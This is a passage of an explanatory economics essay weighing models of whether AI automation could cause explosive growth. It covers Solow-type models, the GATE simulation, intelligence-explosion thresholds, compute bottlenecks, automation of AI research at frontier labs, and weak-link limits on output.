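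*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this effect and takes its name from the dip and later rise in measured productivity. It estimates that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official figure. If that gap had built up over forty years, it would have added a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Poor measurement may therefore conceal a modest acceleration, but not one as large as in forecasts of explosive growth.

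These delays mean that early data on AI are weak evidence in either direction. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* makes this point, noting that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data only years or decades later. David and Wright warn against using electricity as a timetable for computers. Britain built its national grid later than the United States built its regional networks, but British factories caught up in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s because they could adopt methods that Americans had already worked out. Firms can also use AI through computers and networks they already own, though they may still need years to change how they work.

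### Is AI one more general-purpose technology?

Like electricity and computers, AI has uses in almost every industry, is improving quickly, and requires firms to reorganise to get the most from it. Its use in research also has precedents. Jones (2022) counts microscopes, DNA sequencers, computers and the internet as machines that automated parts of research, and US growth stayed near 2 per cent through all of them. Practical use can also lag far behind a successful demonstration. Jones (2026), in slides for a talk in May, cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars raced across a desert for DARPA, the American defence research agency.

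The opposing argument is that earlier machines left most of the thinking to people. Jones notes in his essay that a computer could invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still had to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Research, R in the equation for technology, could therefore grow only as fast as people could supply more of it. If AI could do the whole of a researcher's job, R would also grow with the number of computers, which can increase far faster than a population. Clancy writes in *What if we could automate invention?* that machines that can do everything human inventors and scientists do could lead to accelerating, perhaps unbounded, growth.

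In his 2025 talk, Jones described giving one of OpenAI's early reasoning models a problem from his own work on growth theory. The problem had taken him a couple of hours at a whiteboard, and the model solved it correctly in five minutes. The model made mistakes on other problems, and solving a problem like this is only part of a research project, but earlier technologies such as steam engines and spreadsheets could not do even that part.

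The past 150 years cannot settle which view is right, because both predict the same history. If AI is another general-purpose technology, growth should have stayed near 2 per cent while earlier ones spread. If growth speeds up only when machines can replace researchers, it should also have stayed there, because until recently no machine could. The record contains only a handful of general-purpose technologies and no period in which machines did most of the thinking. Jones's slides present a model, fitted to American data since the 1950s, that also leaves the question open. In it, growth rises slowly if automation continues at its past pace, but reaches double digits within decades if automation advances everywhere as fast as computer chips did.

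The record counts against the belief that any sufficiently powerful technology will raise the growth rate. Electricity changed almost every factory and home, and computers improved 100 million-fold, yet American growth stayed close to 2 per cent. Anyone who predicts a large acceleration therefore needs to show that AI will take over nearly all of the work that earlier machines left to people, including finding new ideas. Evidence that AI is powerful or improving quickly is not enough. Jones finds that possibility of near-complete automation persuasive, but he expects the change to take about 25 years, not five.

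## Why do models predict faster growth when machines replace workers?

In most models that predict a large acceleration, growth speeds up because the number of workers no longer limits it. An economy today can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so workers become the scarce input. If machines could do everything that workers do, the economy could build more machines to do that work. Its growth rate would then depend mainly on what such a machine costs and on whether technology improves as output rises.

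### Why more machines are not enough today

The standard starting point is the model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People save a fraction s of output and invest it in capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year, so:

growth rate of capital = s × Y/K − δ

Suppose people save 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is worth two years of output. Capital then grows by 5 per cent a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05). If the workforce and technology stay the same, output grows only about a third as fast as capital, so each unit of capital produces less and less. Once the capital stock is worth four years of output, all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth stops. If people then doubled their saving to 40 per cent, output would grow until it was 41 per cent higher, then stop growing again.

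Better technology can keep growth going. In the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g / (1 − α). This is faster than g because people invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again. With α at one third and g at 1.33 per cent a year, output per worker grows at 2 per cent a year, the long-run American rate.

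Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this formula to automation. As Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), explain, the economist Joseph Zeira had built a model in which output requires many tasks and α reflects the importance of the tasks that machines do. With technology still improving by 1.33 per cent a year, the formula gives:

| Importance of the tasks machines do (α) | Long-run growth of output per worker |
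|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.0% |
| 1/2 | 2.7% |
| 2/3 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 95% | 27% |

Growth in the model depends on how much work is left for people, so most of the acceleration comes when few tasks are left to automate. But the model fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so the model predicts that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen over that time. For most of the twentieth century, neither rose.

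Aghion and colleagues therefore turn to a version in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks left to people limit total output. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100 per cent, yet the economy grows at a steady rate and capital's share of income settles at about a third. Nearly complete automation can therefore occur with ordinary growth. Models usually produce explosive growth only if machines take over every task, or most tasks very quickly.

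### When the economy can build its own workers

Now suppose that machines can do every task. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, just as doubling both machines and workers did before, and the production function becomes Y = A × K. Here A is output per unit of capital, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. Putting A in place of Y/K in Solow's equation gives:

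growth rate = s × A − δ

No term in this equation falls as capital accumulates, so growth can continue at the same rate even if technology never improves. The rate may still be low. With the same saving and depreciation as before, growth is 15 per cent a year if A is 1, but only 1.7 per cent if A is one third.

The cost of a machine that can replace a worker largely determines A. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can spend on ordinary equipment or on robots that do everything a worker does. If α is one third, robots become worth building once they cost less than twice the economy's capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker, so firms would start building robots once they cost less than roughly $850,000 each. The table gives rough estimates based on these figures and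 the saving and depreciation rates above, assuming that the capital stock is worth three years of output before automation.

| Cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Output per unit of capital (A) | Long-run growth without better technology |
|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | 0.11 | 0% |
| $160,000 | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| $31,000 | 1 | 15% |
| $14,000 | 1.75 | 30% |

A machine that is cheap enough to replace workers can therefore still be far too expensive to make the economy grow quickly. At $850,000, the machines would not produce enough to replace themselves as they wore out. Halving their cost raises A by only 59 per cent, because robots, like human workers, need buildings and ordinary equipment.

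Erdil and Besiroglu did a similar calculation for AI, and the rapid growth of an AI workforce is one of their three drivers of explosive growth. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent if an AI system that does one worker's job costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. If people save 20 per cent, the threshold is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, assuming that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, that software can match the brain's efficiency, and that hardware costs what it did when they wrote in 2023.

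An estimate right at the threshold could easily be on the wrong side of it. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also plausible, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth in their model falls to about 6 per cent. At the rate they cite, hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

Their figure also excludes the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000, and the growth rate in the table above would be between 3 and 4 per cent. Robots may become much cheaper as factories make more of them, and many jobs don't need one. Still, the case for explosive growth from replacing workers with machines depends heavily on the cost of physical work.

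A lack of demand could also limit growth from AI workers. If the human population doubled, the economy might produce twice as much of the same goods for twice as many people. AI workers don't consume, so the existing population would have to buy everything they produced, and people may not want ten times as much of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection and expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the rich would increase output enormously without any new technology.

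People who expect to be much richer might save less, which could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek find that if technology kept improving, saving would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, given standard assumptions about how people value future consumption.

### When technology improves as well

If A rises, so does the growth rate. In the economy where A starts at one third and improves by 1 per cent a year, growth is 2.7 per cent at first, reaches 9 per cent after 70 years and 23 per cent after 140, and keeps rising.

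In that example, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. But a larger economy can also spend more on research, which can improve technology and raise output further. This feedback is another of Erdil and Besiroglu's drivers. It depends on increasing returns, meaning that doubling everything the economy can build or buy more than doubles output.

Suppose output doubles, and the economy responds by doubling both its capital and its research. With full automation, twice the capital produces twice the output. Twice the research does not double the level of technology, because improvements get harder to find. If β, which measures how much harder they get, is 3, technology can rise by 26 per cent before its growth slows to the original rate. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5. Growth speeds up because the first doubling of output has led to more than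 another doubling.

In today's economy the same chain of events dies out. Doubling capital raises output by only 26 per cent, because the number of workers stays the same. Together with the 26 per cent from better technology, output rises by a factor of about 1.6, and each round of the feedback is smaller than the one before. In general, growth accelerates if:

α + 1/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use the estimates from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* to put 1/β at 0.32 for the American economy, so α must exceed 0.68. α is about a third today and would be 1 if machines could do all the work and no other input were scarce. Land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek, and if that share stayed constant α would still be at least 0.95. This leaves a wide margin for error in the estimate of β. The argument assumes that more spending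 produces more research, which would require machines to do much of the research too. It also assumes that growth comes mainly from the amount of research, whereas some economists think institutions matter more.

The first version of Trammell and Korinek's survey follows Aghion and colleagues in calling hyperbolic growth a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, which is milder, the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite. The economy in which A improves by 1 per cent a year is Type I. An economy with full automation, β at 3 and a constant share of output spent on research is Type II, because its growth rate eventually doubles each time output rises sixteenfold.

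Limited natural resources would eventually slow growth, so neither type is a literal prediction, though Trammell and Korinek think a long acceleration could come first. The type of explosion also doesn't determine how soon growth would be fast. With A at 1 and improving by 1 per cent a year, a Type I economy grows at 16 per cent from the start, while a Type II economy that starts at 2 per cent may take more than a century to reach that rate.

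### A burst of growth from partial automation

Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver doesn't require machines to do everything, or to raise the growth rate permanently. If AI took over most tasks within a few years, the one-off rise in output could itself be explosive while it lasted. Suppose that people still do a fraction f of tasks, that machines supply practically unlimited amounts of the rest, and that σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Output then multiplies by:

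(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and people keep a tenth of tasks, output rises a hundredfold. Unlimited production by machines in the automated tasks multiplies total output by ten, and moving all workers into the remaining tasks multiplies it by ten again. If people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold.

The effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, 26 per cent if it takes twenty and 12 per cent if it takes forty. "Practically unlimited" is also a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. They consider this driver weaker than the other two.

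They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They examined nine objections, including regulation and scarce resources, and found none decisive, but they warn against high confidence in either direction.

### Production, research or both

The effect of automation also depends on which work machines take over. Trammell and Korinek's survey, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, compares the main cases. This is a simplified version of its results, all of which concern the long run:

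| Work that machines take over | Condition | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No natural resource limits output | The growth rate keeps rising (Type I) |
| Production | Natural resources keep a constant share of income | Faster but steady |
| Research | Research feedback may be weak or strong | Anything from somewhat faster to hyperbolic |
| Research | Adding researchers helps only up to a limit | Somewhat faster but steady |
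| Research | New inventions quickly destroy the profits from earlier ones | Unclear |
| Both | Very weak research feedback, and natural resources keep a constant share of income | Faster, possibly with a rising rate |
| Both | Most other cases | Hyperbolic (Type II) |

Automating production has a more predictable effect on growth than automating research, because it directly removes the shortage of workers. If machines do only the research, people still have to make the goods, and the effect on growth depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Automated research might still lead to automated production by speeding up the invention of machines that can do the remaining work.

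The second row uses the same formula as the earlier table. If natural resources receive 5 per cent of income and machines do all the work, α is 95 per cent and growth eventually reaches 27 per cent a year. But if output per unit of capital starts at one third, growth takes about 70 years to reach even 10 per cent. The outlook for growth is worse if natural resources become as hard to replace as workers are now, because automating both production and research would then have much the same effect as automating research alone.

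Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but people are still needed to produce what households consume. If α is one third in consumer industries and the number of machines grows by 15 per cent a year, consumption grows by 5 per cent a year. Production of robots and data centres could therefore grow much faster than living standards.

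### GATE: a simulation of the whole loop

The models discussed so far take automation as given. GATE, a simulation from the AI research group Epoch AI, also estimates how quickly automation would happen. Erdil and Besiroglu helped build GATE, and it relies on the same mechanism as their review, so its results don't independently confirm theirs.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

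1. Investment buys computer chips and pays for research into better chips and software.
2. Developers use the resulting computing power to train AI systems and to run them as "digital workers". Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do them all.
3. People, digital workers and other capital produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

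In the GATE model, every task is essential, so the work left to people limits output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6 by default. The model also assumes that expanding chip production quickly is expensive and that a single planner decides how much to invest by weighing consumption now against consumption later.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), world output grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3 per cent a year while automation is under way, according to the launch announcement. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and can exceed 30 per cent when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent of them.

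They then made the assumptions less favourable in three ways. AI developers received only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubted that AI would ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive near full automation.

It is surprising that growth exceeds 20 per cent while people still do most of the work, but the speed of automation seems to explain much of it. With σ at 0.6, fully automating 30 per cent of tasks multiplies the economy's effective labour by at most about 2.5. Effective labour would grow by 20 per cent a year if that took five years, but by only 3 per cent if it took thirty. The early acceleration in GATE therefore looks largely like a one-off burst that depends on how quickly the planner builds computing power.

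GATE leaves out many things, some of which would raise its predicted growth and some of which would lower it. It has no technological progress outside AI, so AI cannot speed up research in fields such as medicine or energy. Adding that feedback would often make growth hyperbolic, and the model would then need limits on energy and materials. In the other direction, GATE lets digital workers do physical jobs without robots, assumes training data never runs short, and includes no new kinds of work for people. It also assumes that AI will be able to do every task once it has enough computing power, so its results cannot show whether full automation is possible. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on such assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

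The planner in GATE invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that major AI firms spent in 2024. World output then grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They suggest that the gap between modelled and actual investment may arise because firms expect to keep only part of the gains, because investors fear regulation or doubt that automation will go so far, or because the model is wrong. They can't tell which explanation matters most, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

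The mismatch is also evidence against GATE's dates. With investment closer to actual levels, automation would come later and take longer, and the early burst of growth would be much weaker. The mismatch casts less doubt on the mechanism, because machines that could cheaply do all the work would remove the shortage of workers whenever they arrived.

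## Could automated research set off runaway growth?

An AI system that can do research can help build its successor, which may be even better at research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The economic version of the claim adds that such AI would speed up research in every field and take over much of production, so growth would rise across the economy.

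AI that improves itself would not necessarily cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" happen, because the improvements might get smaller with each generation. Even if software improved extremely fast, new medicines would still need clinical trials and new machines would still need factories.

### When improvements feed on themselves

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. The simplest model of self-improvement is:

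dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is how much software improves over a short period. Here β is how much harder improvements become to find as software advances, minus how much the better software helps in finding them. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate of S^(−β).

| Returns | Example | Growth rate each time software becomes four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | β = −0.5 | Doubles, and becomes infinite at a finite date |
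| Constant | β = 0 | Stays the same |
| Diminishing | β = 0.5 | Halves, and fades towards zero |

AI improves itself in all three rows, but only increasing returns produce an explosion.

The two parts of β are easier to judge separately. The first, β_S, is the difficulty of finding improvements, as in Charles Jones's equation for research. The second is the effect of better software on the number of researchers. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The net β is then β_S − 1, so growth accelerates only if β_S is below 1.

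Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models like this describe an increase in the number of AI workers but not in their intelligence. Developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent, so Ord treats such models as something of a lower bound.

### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

AI could improve much more than its own software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect several feedback loops in one model. The size of the AI workforce depends on the efficiency of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips the economy can afford. AI workers do some of the research that improves software and chips. They also do some of the research in other fields and some of the production of goods and services. Both of these raise output, and higher output pays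 for more chips and more research. Growth keeps accelerating if:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Davidson and colleagues call this explosive growth, although the growth rate may start far below 30 per cent a year. Each f is the share of formerly human tasks that AI now does. The subscripts stand for the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H, for hardware) and all other research (A). Each β measures how much harder improvements get in that kind of research, and 1−α is labour's share of income before automation.

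Each term is the percentage by which the AI workforce eventually grows again, through that term's route, after an initial increase of 1 per cent.

- **f_Y:** AI does a share f_Y of the work in production, so output and spending on chips eventually rise by f_Y per cent.
- **f_S/β_S:** Software research increases by f_S per cent. Dividing by β_S gives the eventual improvement in software, which is smaller if improvements quickly get harder to find.
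- **f_H/β_H:** Chip research improves the quality of chips in the same way.
- **f_A/((1−α)β_A):** Other research raises the general level of technology by f_A/β_A per cent. As in Solow's model, dividing by labour's share adds the effect of investment in new capital.

If the terms add up to more than 1, each round of growth in the AI workforce causes a larger one. Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H, 3.1 for β_A and 0.6 for labour's share. The condition becomes:

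f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

| Work that AI does | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of tasks everywhere | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| 20% of chip research only | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| All software research only | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| All research outside software and chips only | 0.54 | Faster but steady |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Keeps accelerating |

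In the first row, AI does 13.3 per cent of the work everywhere. If the AI workforce grows by 10 per cent, software research, chip research, other research and the labour used in production each increase by 1.33 per cent. Software eventually improves by 1.33 per cent and chips by 6.65 per cent. Output rises by 1.33 per cent directly and another 0.71 per cent through better technology. Together, the better software, better chips and higher output enlarge the AI workforce by another 10 per cent, and the process repeats.

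Fully automated software research is near the threshold for accelerating progress because β_S is about 1. At exactly 1, AI's help in finding improvements offsets their growing difficulty, and software improves at a steady rate. Progress would accelerate if β_S were 0.9 and slow down if it were 1.1.

Automation can also greatly raise growth without reaching the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

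### Infinity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They set the simulation's parameters to match recent trends in AI. Their column cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

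The starting speed matters as much as the threshold. In the one-equation model, suppose software efficiency triples every year at first. If the net β is −0.2, S becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If it is −0.02, that takes about 45 years. An economy only slightly past the threshold may therefore take decades to grow fast, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

Six years is also a short time for companies to put new technology to use. The simulation assumes that the tasks still done by humans don't slow down the rest of the work, and it starts from a level of automation that nobody has reached yet. The paper presents it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

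Ord raises a different objection, which is that each round of the feedback loop takes time. Progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new AI system always takes at least a month, there can be no such singularity, however large each improvement is. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, for example if dS/dt = S × log S. Progress could still be extraordinarily fast in either case, so Ord's argument gives more reason to doubt that a singularity would occur at a finite date than to expect slow progress.

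### How firm are the estimates?

The 13 per cent threshold depends heavily on chips, which supply two thirds of the feedback in the worked example. The value of 0.2 for β_H reflects the history of Moore's law. If β_H were 0.5, the threshold would rise, and AI would have to do 22 per cent of tasks everywhere, or half of all chip research, to reach it.

There is good reason to expect chips to become harder to improve. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also start from a historical β of about 0.2, but note that experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect improvements to come easily enough for AI-driven progress in chips to accelerate for a time.

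Raising β_S from 1 to 2 would increase the 13 per cent figure only to 14 per cent. But it could change the outcome of the six-year simulation, because the total for that economy would fall from 1.33 to 0.83 and growth would no longer run away.

A value of 2 is at the top of the plausible range. The estimates that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collect imply a β_S of 0.7 for image recognition, 0.9 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 1.25 for computer chess. After allowing for limited computing power, they consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. In what they describe as a rough research note, they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% if only software research were automated, and at about 90% if AI and robots also designed and built the chips. Neither figure includes the effect of regulation or other human obstacles.

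Language models are the most relevant case, but the data on them are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) based one estimate on OpenAI's growth after late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight in research, in line with its share of spending, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language-model software became about three times as efficient each year, almost matching the growth in research input, which implies a β_S just above 1.

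That calculation misses ideas that OpenAI took from academic research. If Ho and Whitfill could count all the research behind these models, they would probably find slower research growth and a lower β_S. They also had only an average rate of software progress, which may hide a recent acceleration.

### Researchers without enough chips

Automated researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If AI increased the number of researchers tenfold but the computing power for experiments stayed the same, total research effort would rise only 2.2-fold under Ho and Whitfill's weights. This is equivalent to tripling β_S, which puts all of their estimates, including those for image recognition and game-playing AI, on the side of the threshold where progress fades.

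This result counts mainly against an explosion driven by software alone. In the full model of Davidson and colleagues, better chips and higher output would also increase computing power, though chip factories take years to build.

The shortage could matter even more if extra researchers were a poor substitute for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which researchers and experiments are mild complements, so that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold at most. That limit rules out infinite growth but would still allow about thirty years of progress at today's pace in a single year.

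In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. Two versions of their model gave divergent results. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly sized computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

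### The tasks that AI cannot do

The 13 per cent threshold also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. At that value, enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of research tasks and the AI workforce grows a millionfold. With σ at 1, research output rises about sixfold and would keep rising if the workforce grew further. With σ at 0.5, research output could never rise by more than 32 per cent.

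Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still accelerate with such bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A fixed 13 per cent would no longer be sufficient, and their threshold does not measure how fast automation spreads.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines how strong these bottlenecks are. He cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which implies a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. Those estimates come from differences between research collaborators, so they are only indirect evidence about machines.

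Machines and other non-labour inputs already account for about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they now do in research, and σ were 0.5, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could not improve half of those inputs, such as telescopes and laboratory buildings, the figure would be 1.44. Benjamin Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was a radical advance in one important task, but by itself it has not made drug design much faster.

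Having machines take over more tasks has a far larger effect than making them better at the tasks they already do. The speed-ups in the next table are upper limits, because they are calculated as if machines were infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks that people do now. If it took over 80 per cent, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as they are today. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields where research is nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics, and much smaller ones where experiments take up much of the work, such as drug development. Rapid progress in a few fields would also raise total output by less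 than an average across fields suggests, because the economy depends on the slow ones too.

These figures describe the first effect of better AI on a fixed research budget. They leave out the feedback loops in which faster research leads to further automation and more funding, so growth might not settle down afterwards. However, they show that the initial boost to these loops would be small unless AI could do a large share of research.

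### How much AI research do machines already do?

AI companies have automated coding very quickly. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November the share was above 90 per cent, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

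Neither figure is the f_S in the explosion condition, because a company could write all its code with AI and still rely on people to choose experiments and interpret the results. A closer measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

If that 26 per cent were the right value of f_S, software research would contribute about a quarter of the total needed for runaway growth. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI effort on those tasks could make research at most 1.8 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of tasks, the limit by the same formula would be 100 times, so another rise like the one between March and August would matter far more than the present level.

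The remaining tasks may be harder to automate. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Most tests measure software engineering, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes, and give little information about whether AI can choose which ideas to pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that real research has ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

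The same report describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely AI was to soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts put the probability at only 18 per cent. The report appeared in February, before the rapid rise in autonomous work at Anthropic.

### Why the effect by 2030 could still be small

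Anton Korinek, who worked out the explosion condition with three colleagues, also wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) with Charles Jones and others. In that paper's model, AI-driven research speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but this raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in the most extreme of the three scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, where Korinek now works, published the paper.

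In this model, research receives a set share of GDP, about 3.5 per cent in 2024. AI increases research only by making the economy larger, so if GDP is 32 per cent higher in 2030, as in the extreme scenario, research is 32 per cent higher too. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 per cent a year, and a third more research adds only about half a percentage point to that growth. Because most of the increase in GDP comes after 2027, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. If research stayed at the higher level, the stock would end up about 10 per cent larger, but only after decades.

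In the model, research also depends on physical tasks that AI cannot do, and new ideas make people more productive without automating any more work. The second assumption leaves out the feedback loops that drive the explosion condition. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Korinek and colleagues choose in advance how fast AI improves and how many tasks it takes over. Any speedup from AI improving itself would be part of that assumed path and would appear in the model as automation of ordinary work instead of faster research. Their small number is therefore compatible with AI improving itself quickly, but it does show that research across the rest of the economy would take a long time to raise productivity, so rapid growth by 2030 would have to come mainly from AI doing existing work.

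## How much would the tasks left to people hold growth back?

Even if AI takes over most existing work within a few years, output may rise much less than one would expect, because some essential tasks would still depend on people. Economists call such tasks weak links. They improve slowly and limit total output, however productive the other tasks become. Charles Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

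Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links would slow AI's effect on growth. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper, but one task is a poor substitute for another. A delivery company can replace its bookkeepers with software, but it can't make up for a shortage of drivers by doing more bookkeeping. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 in their main results.

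### Infinite software, 2 per cent more output

Total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ that the economy does of each task and on the task's importance αᵢ:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited quantities contributes zero to the sum. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum also equals its share of GDP. If tasks that make up a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, a fraction 1−s of the sum remains. Solving for Y shows that output multiplies by:

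(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, this works like a job done one stage after another. When a stage that took a third of the time becomes instantaneous, the job takes two thirds as long, so a worker can finish 50 per cent more jobs in a day, which matches the formula's result.

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, which is half of labour's two-thirds share. The last column shows what would happen if machines became infinitely good at almost everything.

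| σ | Output multiplies by: software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (33% of GDP) | Nearly all work (95% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1 every entry would be infinite. The table already assumes perfect machines in every cell, so its results depend far more on σ than on how good the machines are.

The formula also leaves out two things that would make the gains larger. First, people whose work disappears could do other work. If the displaced cognitive workers took up the remaining human tasks, and did them as well as the people already doing them, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. At σ = 0.5 it would double. Second, the list of automated tasks would grow, because unlimited software would soon take over work that people do today and that the statistics don't count as software.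 The 2 per cent figure shows how little the economy would gain from more of the software it already uses, and isn't a forecast of what AI that writes software would do.

Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, reached much larger numbers with a similar equation. Barnett had a language model classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. If AI did all of that work and half of the displaced workers moved to other tasks, GDP would roughly double at σ = 0.5. It would rise more than tenfold at σ = 10, which Barnett considers more likely. If the increase took a decade, GDP would grow about 7 per cent a year in the first case and over 25 per cent in the second.

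### Baumol's cost disease

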